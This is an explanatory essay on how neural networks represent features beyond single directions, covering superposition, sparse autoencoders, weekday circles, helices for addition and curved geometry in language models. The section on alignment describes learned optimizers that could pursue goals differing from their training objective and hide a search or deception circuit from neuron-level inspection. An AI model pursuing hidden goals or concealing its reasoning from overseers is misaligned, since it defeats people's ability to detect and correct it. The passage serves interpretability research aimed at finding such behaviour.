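# Circles, Curves and Other Representations That Are Not Single Directions in Neural Networks

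## Features as directions, and three ways to depart from them

Each layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and interpretability research tries to work out what they represent. Most of this research assumes that each concept a network has learned corresponds to one direction in the space of activations. This works for many concepts, but some language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and a few small networks use codes in which no direction belongs to any one item. How serious these exceptions are depends a lot on the meaning of "linear", which researchers have used in more than one sense.

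### Activations, features and directions

If a layer has d neurons, its activations for a given input form a vector in d-dimensional space. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, the central vector is the residual stream. Each token (a word or a fragment of one) has its own residual stream, which begins as the token's embedding. Each layer then adds the output of an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the stream at any depth as the sum of the embedding and everything that earlier components have added.

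A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being in Arabic. Some neurons match one feature neatly, but many do not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a unit that responds to only one meaning monosemantic. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect features to line up with individual coordinates because, as *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out, one could apply a random linear transformation to the space, undo it in the weights that follow, and have exactly the same model.

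The same paper made the linear representation hypothesis popular. The hypothesis claims that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

h(x) ≈ α₁(x)φ₁ + α₂(x)φ₂ + …

Here h(x) is the activation for input x, φ₁ is the direction of the first feature and α₁(x) is its strength. The strengths may depend on the input in complicated ways, but the activation must be a linear function of the strengths.

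In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) count two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and complain that the literature has not consistently treated the hypothesis as falsifiable. Its weak form holds that some features are directions, and its strong form holds that all of them are. One good counterexample would refute the strong form, but the weak form allows so much that it is hard to say what would count against it.

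Most of the evidence for the weak form comes from probes and interventions. A linear probe is a dot product, fitted on examples, that gives a feature's strength from the activations. If it works, the activations contain the information. In an intervention, researchers change the activations during a run and measure the effect on later layers or the output, which tests whether the model uses the information. Steering is an intervention meant to change behaviour, usually by adding a multiple of one direction to the activations. Lee and colleagues cite an example in which strengthening one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet shifted its output towards the topic of the Golden Gate Bridge. Successful steering doesn't rule out other structures. As Barez and colleagues note, a direction that controls whether a model refuses requests need not be the only thing in the model that represents refusal.

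### Superposition, and two ways to undo it

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other. If the angles only need to be close to right angles, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. Superposition uses this extra room to store more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent from nine inputs in ten, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a dot product of about 0.31, so each active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active too. This interference causes little error if features rarely occur together.

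Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, but it is not the only cause, so finding a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that neurons also become polysemantic when a set of perpendicular feature directions is rotated away from them, even though there are no more features than dimensions.

The usual tool for recovering crowded features is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few at a time. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

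L = ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁, with z = ReLU(Wh + b).

The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and z lists how strongly each one is active. W and b are learned weights and biases, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction, so it penalises lost information. The second term adds up the strengths in z and pushes most of them to zero, and λ controls how strongly it does so. Researchers usually fix the columns of D at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making z any sparser. Bricken and colleagues broke a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features this way, and found them far easier to interpret than the neurons.

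Some theory supports the hope that such a dictionary is the right one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) assumes that activations are sums of at most K directions and that the inputs cover every combination of features. It proves that any other efficient dictionary must then sometimes use at least 2K directions to describe a single input. However, a circle casts doubt on the assumption that activations are sums of directions.

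The other remedy is a monosemanticity constraint, a training penalty or architectural rule meant to give the network single-meaning units from the start. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022) reports one network in which 503 of 512 features each had exactly one neuron to itself, with no loss in performance. The approach has worked less well in language models. Bricken and colleagues trained some in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

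Their explanation uses one neuron, which is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. So the standard training objective for language models favours a neuron that fires for two features. Work on such training still continues. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), for instance, describes models trained to work in simpler, more traceable steps.

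### Seven days in seven dimensions, or in two

A network could represent which day of the week a sentence is about by giving each day its own direction, with all seven at right angles. The vector for each day then has a dot product of 1 with its own direction and 0 with the other six. A weighted sum of these seven dot products can recover any property of the day. For example, weights from 0 to 6 give the day's position in the week.

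Two dimensions are also enough. We can number the days from Monday = 0 to Sunday = 6 and put day k on a circle of radius 1 at angle 2πk/7.

| Day | Angle | Dot product with Monday's direction | Dot product with the perpendicular direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tuesday | 51° | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Wednesday | 103° | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| Thursday | 154° | −0.90 | 0.43 |
| Friday | 206° | −0.90 | −0.43 |
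| Saturday | 257° | −0.22 | −0.97 |
| Sunday | 309° | 0.62 | −0.78 |

A dot product can still pick out each day. Monday scores 1 on its own direction and its neighbours score about 0.62, so a neuron with a threshold between those values fires only for Monday, and the same method works for the other six days. But no single direction gives the position in the week. Along Monday's direction, Tuesday and Sunday score the same. Tilting the direction breaks this tie, but the dot product with any direction rises over half the circle and falls over the other half, so it cannot increase steadily from Monday to Sunday. Recovering the angle requires both coordinates in the plane of the circle and an arctangent, which is nonlinear.

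The circle also makes combinations of days ambiguous. The hypothesis says a network should add the vectors for Monday and Wednesday when both are present, but their sum is Tuesday's vector, 1.25 times as long. Seven perpendicular directions would avoid this confusion. The circle uses five fewer dimensions, but it is safe only if one day is active at a time.

The weekday circle looks a lot like the toy model's pentagon, but the pentagon's five features were unrelated, and their arrangement was just an efficient way to pack them. In the weekday circle, the order of the points reflects the order of the days. A plot of points around a ring is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

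### Three departures

Researchers have used "nonlinear representation" for three different things. The mildest is a feature that needs several dimensions but otherwise behaves as the linear representation hypothesis says. Chris Olah, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), acknowledged that *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they are linear in the mathematical sense, meaning that they combine by addition and grow stronger by scaling. A two-dimensional feature can do both. Olah thinks linearity is the claim that matters, because most interpretability work could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, whereas a failure of addition and scaling would force researchers to start over.

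Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a test for whether a feature needs its extra dimensions. If some rotation and shift of the axes splits the feature into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that never occur together, as breeds of dog might, then it is several smaller features. The weekday circle does not split easily in either way. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are far from independent, and every day except Monday has two nonzero coordinates in the table. Real data seldom pass or fail such a test exactly, so Engels and colleagues score features by degree. Their version of superposition replaces each direction φ with a low-dimensional subspace, and each strength α with a vector in that subspace.

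A further claim is that the points form a curve and that position along the curve carries the meaning. Researchers call such a curve, or a surface that works the same way, a feature manifold. The weekday circle sits inside a plane, and each of its points can scale up and down, so it can be linear in Olah's sense and curved in this one. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre of the circle, where the activation hardly indicates any day, while the route along the circle passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same problem when steering a language model. Steering in a straight line tended to push the model's predictions away from the intended distribution, and following the curve kept them closer.

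Olah suggests testing whether a curve is continuous, rather than a set of separate points, by checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" lands between Tuesday and Wednesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions whether the weekday circles in language models are continuous.

The most radical departure is a code that stores several items in the same subspace. For example, the digits 3 and 7 can be stored as the single number 3.7, where they share one dimension and differ only in scale. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found small networks that store sequences in roughly this way, and called the result an onion representation. Circles refute the idea that every feature is one-dimensional, but onion representations are a problem for the strong hypothesis even if features can have any number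 of dimensions.

### What a linear readout can recover

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that activations are a weighted sum of feature vectors. Linear accessibility means that a dot product recovers each feature's strength to within a small error. Features can be linearly represented without being linearly accessible. For example, 3.7 stores two digits linearly, as 1 × 3 + 0.1 × 7, but no single constant multiplier recovers the second digit from every number stored this way. Recovering it requires rounding down, subtracting and rescaling. Accessibility matters for the next layer because a layer begins with a linear operation, so it can pick up an accessible feature in a single step.

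Accessibility also requires more neurons. Suppose a layer has to store m features, of which at most k are active at once. With a nonlinear decoder, the number of neurons needed grows in proportion to k log(m/k). Garg and colleagues prove that linear decoding needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons, and that on the order of k² log m is enough. Doubling k therefore roughly doubles the number of neurons needed with a nonlinear decoder and roughly quadruples it with a linear one. They also prove that adding a threshold to the linear readout does not help much in general, although it worked for the weekdays because only one day was active.

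Researchers can easily misjudge whether a network encodes information linearly. Lee and colleagues recount a case involving a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested a nonlinear code. But linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%, so the code was linear and the researchers had been looking for the wrong feature. Bricken and colleagues worried about the opposite mistake, that a sufficiently powerful decoder might extract features the model itself cannot use.

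### Why the question arises in alignment

AI alignment researchers care about how networks represent features because training might produce a network that pursues goals of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for ones that score well on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The training process is an optimizer, and the network it produces could be one too, called a learned optimizer or mesa-optimizer. Programmers don't specify the learned objective, which can match the intended one throughout training and differ from it later. For example, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red might learn to seek doors, or to seek red things. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the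 algorithm it runs and cannot simply be inferred from its behaviour. A bottle cap, for instance, keeps water in but does no search. Researchers therefore have to examine the network's internals. Elhage and colleagues hoped that a complete list of a model's features would help to show that certain circuits, such as ones for deliberate deception, do not exist. In a network of monosemantic neurons, that list is the list of neurons, and Jermyn and colleagues, Hubinger among them, then tried to build such networks. But if a network can run a search on positions along a curve, or on magnitudes stacked in the same few dimensions, every neuron on the list could have one clear meaning and the search might still go unnoticed.

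## The view that circles and curves are still linear representations

Some researchers think the weekday circle fits the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah made this case in a 2024 note for Anthropic, prompted by the work of Engels and colleagues on circular features. Engels and colleagues largely agree. In their paper's title, they deny only that every feature is "one-dimensionally linear", and they accept that their circles are linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace. The remaining questions are what exactly makes a curve linear and whether language models contain many such curves.

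### Adding and scaling

Olah's two conditions for a linear representation are that features combine by adding their vectors (composition as addition) and that a stronger feature has a longer vector (intensity as scaling). If v(z) is the vector for value z of a feature such as the weekday, the feature adds a·v(z) to the activation at intensity a.

Scaling tightly limits the shape of a manifold. Multiplying v(z) by every positive number gives a ray from the origin, and every point on that ray must mean the same thing, so only the angle can determine the meaning. A weekday circle of radius 1 around the origin meets this condition. Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), and (1.24, 1.56) is a stronger Tuesday. If the circle's centre moves to (3, 0), the point midway between Thursday and Friday is at (2, 0) and Monday is at (4, 0), so doubling the intensity of that midpoint would give Monday. Adding a third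 dimension and placing the circle in a plane above the origin avoids this, because the rays through the circle then form a cone and each ray meets the circle only once.

GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, seems to use the cone. Principal components are perpendicular directions ordered by how much a set of points varies along them. Engels and colleagues usually saw GPT-2's circles best in the second and third components, because the first tracked intensity and the circle's radius grew along it.

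If a network represented the year 1950 as 1,950 times a fixed vector, doubling the intensity would give the year 3900. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) describes a way to avoid this. One direction gets a weight proportional to the number, and a perpendicular direction gets whatever weight keeps the total length constant. The numbers then lie along an arc, and each has its own ray from the origin. In the paper's general formula, an activation is a sum of terms ρ(x)v(x), where ρ(x) is how strongly a feature is present and v(x) is a unit vector whose direction can change with the feature's value. If v is fixed, the formula reduces to the ordinary linear representation hypothesis.

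Modell and colleagues also hypothesise that values and directions correspond one to one and continuously. A timeline should then appear as an unbroken curve, and the colour wheel as a closed loop. In GPT-2, the order of the twentieth-century years along the curve matched the calendar with a rank correlation above 0.99. Recent years were further apart, and the spacing fitted a logarithmic scale counting back from 2019.

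Addition requires less of the geometry, since it is enough for a manifold to be almost orthogonal to the other features. But this condition covers only sums of different features. Monday and Wednesday are two values of the same feature, so the condition doesn't prevent them from adding up to Tuesday.

### Why existing methods would survive

Olah describes each ray of a manifold as like a one-dimensional feature with a fixed meaning. The weekday circle is then a continuous family of such features, none of them special. A probe for Monday still finds a direction, and steering toward Monday still adds one, so the evidence from probes and steering applies to the circle with little change.

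It would be far worse if features did not combine by addition. A transformer layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix W, and W(h₁ + h₂) = Wh₁ + Wh₂, so researchers can follow each feature's contribution through the weights separately. Without addition they could not do this, and Olah thinks how to interpret weights would be an open question again.

The circle can be linear in this sense without being linearly accessible, because Monday's direction gives a reading of 0.62 on Tuesday when it should give 0. A flat boundary can still separate Monday from the other days, but *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) warns that a network cannot easily use features that are only separable. Olah considered making "almost linearly readable" a third condition but was unsure how to formalise it or whether it belonged in the definition.

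Olah also suspected that models bend manifolds through extra dimensions to separate neighbouring values. If so, the small leftover components that look like noise might matter. Modell and colleagues found such bending in Mistral 7B, an open language model. Its weekday and month loops look like flat circles in two dimensions, but they also bend through a third.

### When a feature needs its extra dimensions

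If features can have any dimension, the linear representation hypothesis may rule nothing out, because one could call the whole activation space a single feature and every network would then satisfy the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that even deliberately nonlinear codes can count as linear ones "with more exotic features".

Engels and colleagues' test of whether a feature splits into smaller ones guards against this. Formally, a feature is a function f from the inputs on which it is active to vectors of some fixed dimension. It is reducible if a rotation and a shift can split its coordinates into two groups, a and b, so that the distribution of the points takes one of these forms:

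p(a, b) = p(a)p(b)

p(a, b) = w·p₁(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·p₂(a, b)

The first equation describes a separable feature, whose parts are statistically independent. The second describes a mixture, in which b is exactly zero for a share w of the inputs (δ puts all its probability at zero). These inputs do not overlap with the rest.

To score features by degree, Engels and colleagues use two indices. The separability index S is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, meaning the number of bits that one part gives about the other. The mixture index M is the largest share of points that fits inside a thin band:

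M = max P( |v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²] )

The maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. The parameter ε sets the width of the band and is 0.1. An irreducible feature has a high S and a low M.

If each weekday has its own perpendicular direction, projecting onto Monday's direction sends the other six days to zero, so M is 6/7, or 0.86. If the days lie on a circle, the best band contains only two of the seven, so M falls to 2/7, or 0.29. S is about 1.95 bits, out of the 2.81 bits needed to identify a day.

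Seven exact points on a circle are still a mixture under the strict definition, because a line can pass through two of them. Only a continuous circle avoids this, and its M is about 0.22. The scores also don't depend on what the points represent. A pentagon of five unrelated features that never occur together would have an M of 0.40, much closer to the weekday circle's M than to that of seven perpendicular directions. The indices measure how well points fill a plane, so someone still has to check whether the order of the points means anything.

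With this definition, Engels and colleagues state a multidimensional superposition hypothesis:

h(x) ≈ V₁f₁(x) + V₂f₂(x) + …

Each fᵢ is a low-dimensional irreducible feature that is active on few inputs, and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into the activation space. Any two unit vectors from different features' subspaces must have a dot product no larger than some small δ. This is stricter than ordinary superposition, where one can treat a circle as two separate directions and ignore the dependence between them.

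There is still room for exponentially many features, but giving them extra dimensions can greatly reduce how many fit. In the construction that Engels and colleagues use for their proof, going from one-dimensional to two-dimensional features reduces the exponent as much as cutting the size of the activation space to a quarter. The true reduction may be smaller, since their upper and lower bounds are far apart.

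### Searching a dictionary for circles

Engels and colleagues looked for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, even though these learn single directions. If an autoencoder's dictionary has only two directions in the plane of a circle, most points on the circle need both, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large dictionary therefore tends to contain many directions around the circle, each used for nearby points. Neighbouring directions have high cosine similarity, so a clustering algorithm can group them.

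For GPT-2, they took about 25,000 dictionary directions from layer 7 and grouped them into 1,000 clusters by the angles between them. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations using only its directions, skipping inputs that activated none of them. They then projected the rebuilt points onto planes of neighbouring principal components, measured S and M in each plane, and averaged the results. On artificial data containing two circles, the clustering and rebuilding recovered both almost exactly.

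Ranked by S × (1 − M), the weekday cluster came 9th of the 1,000, the month cluster 28th and the year cluster 15th. A different way of combining the scores put them 8th, 105th and 12th. Engels and colleagues had already spotted the three circles by eye while looking through about 500 clusters, so the ranks show that the indices agree with human judgement on those three, but not that high-scoring clusters are generally meaningful.

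Mistral 7B gave a similar result. Its dictionary of 65,536 directions produced about 2,700 clusters, and Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 of them by hand. They again found weekdays and months, but no other clear cases. They say they don't know why there were so few. They may have failed to recognise some features, most multidimensional features may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak, or there may not be many to find. If there are few, Olah's definition is still right to allow for curves, but researchers will seldom encounter them.

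### Sums of manifolds, only some of them rays

Work from 2026 has filled in the geometry. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) models activations as an "additive mixture of manifolds", in which each activation is a sum of points taken from different manifolds. The set of all such sums is a Minkowski sum. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write the same idea as

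h = Σ aⱼcⱼ + Σ pᵣ

and call it the weak linear representation hypothesis. Each cⱼ is an ordinary feature direction with a positive strength aⱼ, so it traces out a ray. Each pᵣ is a point on some other curve or surface. All of these parts are nearly orthogonal, and in the strong version there are only rays.

Mackey and colleagues also propose a way to separate the rays from the circles. The tangent space at a point consists of the directions in which one can start to move without leaving the manifold. On a ray, these directions lie along the vector itself, so projecting the vector onto its tangent space leaves it unchanged. On a circle around the origin, they are at right angles to the vector, so the projection is zero. For example, Monday is at (1, 0) and its tangent direction is (0, 1). Projecting an activation onto its tangent space should therefore keep the rays and delete the circles.

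To test this, they trained a small network to add numbers modulo 53 and to reconstruct a sparse list of eight numbers. The network used two circles for the addition and ordinary directions for the list. After projection onto the tangent space, the network still reconstructed the list almost perfectly, but its accuracy on addition fell to chance. Keeping only the part perpendicular to the tangent space preserved the addition and badly damaged the reconstruction. This was an easy case because the network had enough dimensions for everything and the circles were nearly perfect.

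They then tested three open language models, using a linear tool called the J-lens to read likely words from the activations. In Qwen-2.5 7B, keeping only the tangent part gave an equal or better readout on all six sets of tasks. On arithmetic, however, the perpendicular part worked better in OLMo-2 7B, and LLaMA-3.2 3B did worse when either part was missing. These results fit the view that most readable content is on rays and arithmetic is an exception, although a linear tool might favour content on rays anyway.

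If a circular feature varies in intensity, its points fill a disc or a cone, and moving a point outwards keeps it on the manifold. Each vector then lies in its own tangent space, as on a ray, so the projection preserves it. The test can therefore distinguish circles of fixed intensity, like those in the small network, from linear features, but it would classify a cone like GPT-2's as linear, as Olah's definition does.

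### Which representations count as the same

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that the hypothesis is really a family of claims. A claim about what the model represents should survive changes of coordinates that leave its outputs the same, so researchers have to say which changes they regard as harmless. A group, in this setting, is a collection of allowed changes. Yao and colleagues consider three, which have different consequences for a circle:

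| Allowed changes | What they preserve | What happens to a circle |
|---|---|---|
| Affine: any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Straight lines, subspaces and their dimensions | It can become an ellipse |
| Similarity: rotation, reflection and uniform scaling, plus a shift | Angles as well | It stays a circle |
| Isometry: rotation and reflection, plus a shift | Lengths and distances as well | It stays a circle of the same radius |

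A plane remains a plane under all three transformations, so Yao and colleagues see no conflict between a two-dimensional circle and linearity. But saying that the weekdays are evenly spaced around a circle is a stronger claim than saying that they occupy a plane, because it requires angles to be meaningful. Olah's rays also need a fixed zero, which a shift moves, so Olah allows a constant offset to move the zero point of every feature. Mackey and colleagues think the usual choice of zero is reasonable because many transformers rescale each activation by its length.

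The choice of geometry also affects evidence. If we stretch the first axis to twice its length, a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), but a probe (1, 1) must become (0.5, 1) to keep giving the same readings. The two no longer point the same way, so a researcher who treats them as a single direction has assumed a particular geometry, usually without mentioning it.

One could object that the angles and lengths in a particular trained network are facts about that network, whatever other coordinates are possible. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that anyone drawing a more general conclusion has to show that the same geometry appears across training runs, and that researchers rarely do.

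### One curve, or several features that occur together

Olah concedes that any multidimensional feature can probably be described as a collection of one-dimensional ones. A circle, for instance, can be described by a cosine and a sine. Continuity might make it more natural to treat the circle as one feature. Engels and colleagues reported that Mistral 7B roughly passes a version of the "midnight on Tuesday" test. Olah also asks whether some set of directions is a particularly natural basis, as the seven days would be if nothing lay between them.

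Continuity is limited evidence for a single circular feature, because separate features can also produce points between the days. If Tuesday and Wednesday are separate features and the midnight between them activates both at half strength, their sum lands midway between the two days, at 90% of the circle's radius. For neighbouring months, the figure is 97%. A point slightly inside the circle doesn't rule out a circular feature, because if intensity scales distance from the centre, the point could represent midnight at slightly lower intensity.

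Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, look at the training data instead. They distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate that something is present, from value-coding features, which encode a quantity such as a coordinate or a cosine. When presence-coding features often occur together, compression can arrange them in a meaningful shape even if each is one-dimensional. If a shape appears without such correlation, they take it as a sign that the model has learned the values themselves.

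One test used a small network trained to identify which of eight compass directions leads from one US city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated. The network still learned a map, and linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities held out from the probes' training with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the two coordinate directions lowered the network's accuracy from 98% to just 93%, while removing those two directions lowered it to 22%. The demonstration works well, but month names do occur together in a yearly cycle in ordinary text, so the criterion alone cannot rule out a manifold for months.

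Prieto and colleagues also raise a problem for Olah's scaling condition. Doubling a cosine of 0.5 gives 1, which is the cosine of a different angle and doesn't represent the original angle more strongly. Circles can still meet the condition if the cosine and sine are treated as one two-dimensional feature and scaled together, because the angle then stays the same. But doubling both coordinates of a city gives a different place, so the map is linear in Olah's sense only if the network adds a third direction for intensity, as in the cone. Prieto and colleagues conclude that value-coding features may be an exception to mathematical linearity, even though a linear probe decodes them almost perfectly.

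In an appendix, Engels and colleagues consider a definition based on interventions. For a given set of prompts, it uses the smallest subspace for which copying the contents from any prompt to any other always makes the model give the first prompt's answer on the second. If that subspace has more than one dimension, the representation is multidimensional for that task. They did not make this their main definition because it requires choosing the prompts in advance, which rules out an open-ended search. But it would count the weekday circle as multidimensional if the model needed the whole plane to answer correctly, regardless of where midnight on Tuesday fell.

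## The view that models compute with curved geometry

The shape of a network's weekday circle matters little if the network only reads the weekday back from it. Some researchers claim that networks also calculate with curves, by rotating them and lining them up with one another. The best evidence comes from adding numbers and deciding where to break a line of text, two kinds of task in which researchers have traced most of the steps between input and output.

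### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and giving the remainder after dividing by 113. The numbers therefore wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and learned to answer almost all of the other pairs correctly, so it cannot have simply memorised the answers.

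The embedding of each number a contains cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This pair is a Fourier feature, meaning a number represented by the cosine and sine of an angle, so that its values repeat with a fixed period. Adding two numbers now means adding their angles, and the angle-sum identities give the cosine and sine of the total directly:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

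sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For a fixed b, cos(wb) and sin(wb) are constants, so the two equations are a linear map that adds b by rotating the point for a through the angle wb. But b changes between inputs, so the network has to multiply a's coordinates by b's, which a linear map cannot do. The attention and MLP layers perform this multiplication.

The weekday circle, which works modulo 7, is a small example. Friday is number 4, at (−0.90, −0.43), and Saturday is number 5, at (−0.22, −0.97). The first identity gives (−0.90)(−0.22) − (−0.43)(−0.97) = −0.22, and the second gives (−0.43)(−0.22) + (−0.90)(−0.97) = 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) is Wednesday, number 2, which is the remainder when 4 + 5 = 9 is divided by 7.

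To pick an answer, the network scores every candidate c by cos(w(a + b − c)). This is the dot product of the point for a + b with the point for c, so it needs only a linear step. With 113 numbers on one circle, the correct candidate scores 1 and the next-best candidate scores 0.998. The network widens this gap by adding the scores from five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with k = 14 but −0.99 on the one with k = 35. If all five circles count equally, that answer gets a total of 1.4, and the correct answer gets 5.

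Nanda and colleagues then tested whether this account was complete. They found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with these products raised the loss by only 3% and did not change the accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made performance much worse, while removing all the others lowered the loss by 70%. When they deleted the ten directions that carry the cosine and sine of the sum for each circle, the loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

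### A different algorithm on the same circles

Finding a circle does not reveal which algorithm uses it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59. They call the method above the Clock. Some of their networks had constant attention weights, which made it hard to multiply the two inputs. These networks used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

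The Pizza begins by averaging the points for a and b. This blends them, as Monday and Wednesday blended into Tuesday, but the blend is useful for addition because it points at half the angle of a + b, or in exactly the opposite direction. The network then only has to double the angle. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value. Opposite directions give the same result, so it doesn't matter which way the average points.

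This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 average to the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. Several circles help, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a Pizza network, it was 32.8% accurate, compared with 91.4% when they kept three.

Many of their networks did not use circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6–12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test of circularity. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis. Circles are still a common solution to modular addition, and they also appear outside transformers that read numbers as tokens. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*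 (2026) found periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image-generating network that had learned to add pictures of numbers.

### Numbers on a helix

These small networks learned nothing but modular addition, which suits circles unusually well. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three general language models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on ordinary sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ordinary addition does not wrap around, so the models need more than circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the activation for a number a as a linear map applied to nine quantities:

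a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With a single period T, the points would form a helix, the shape of a spring. With four periods, all the circles share one straight axis, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call the result a generalized helix. A number's position on the circle with period 10 depends on its last digit, and its position on the circle with period 2 depends on whether it is even. For example, 27 and 57 have the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and differ only on the circle with period 100 and along the axis.

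To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers ran a model on a sum, replaced the activation of the first number with that of a different number, and measured how much this raised the score of the new correct answer. In GPT-J, copying the whole activation raised it by 8.34. Copying only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for nine principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

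In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9–14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. The MLPs in layers 14–18 then produce a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19–27 turn it into an answer. This looks like the Clock, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, which they suspect uses the angle-sum identities. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama than in the other two models, and in GPT-J the helix did worse than principal components on three other tasks, including integer division. There is therefore stronger evidence that these models represent numbers on a helix when they add than that they rotate the helix.

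Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles for addition because circles make it more accurate, even though a + b is already a linear function of a and b. On a long line, a little noise can turn 41 into 42, but on the circle with period 10 the two are 36° apart. They compare using circles to adding with written digits instead of a slide rule, and their preliminary results suggest that GPT-J would be much less accurate if it relied on the line.

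### Counting characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) give the most complete account of this kind of computation in a large model. Their paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. In one prompt, lines have at most 50 characters, and the last line ends with "also called" after 42 characters. The word "tin" would fit on that line, but if the next word is "aluminum", the model should predict a newline. The model receives each token as an integer that does not give the token's length, so it has to count the characters since the last newline, infer the width from earlier lines, subtract, and compare the result with the length of the likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Haiku predicted the newlines correctly with high probability by the third line.

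Gurnee and colleagues first looked for the count with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, and found ten dictionary features that depended on it. Each was active over one range of counts, for example 35–55 or 45–65, and the ranges grew wider further along the line. Neighbouring ranges overlapped, so the features seemed to be approximating a curve. To see this curve, they averaged the residual stream at layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. In the first three components, the averages form a curve like a helix, which the ten features together reproduce with slight kinks.

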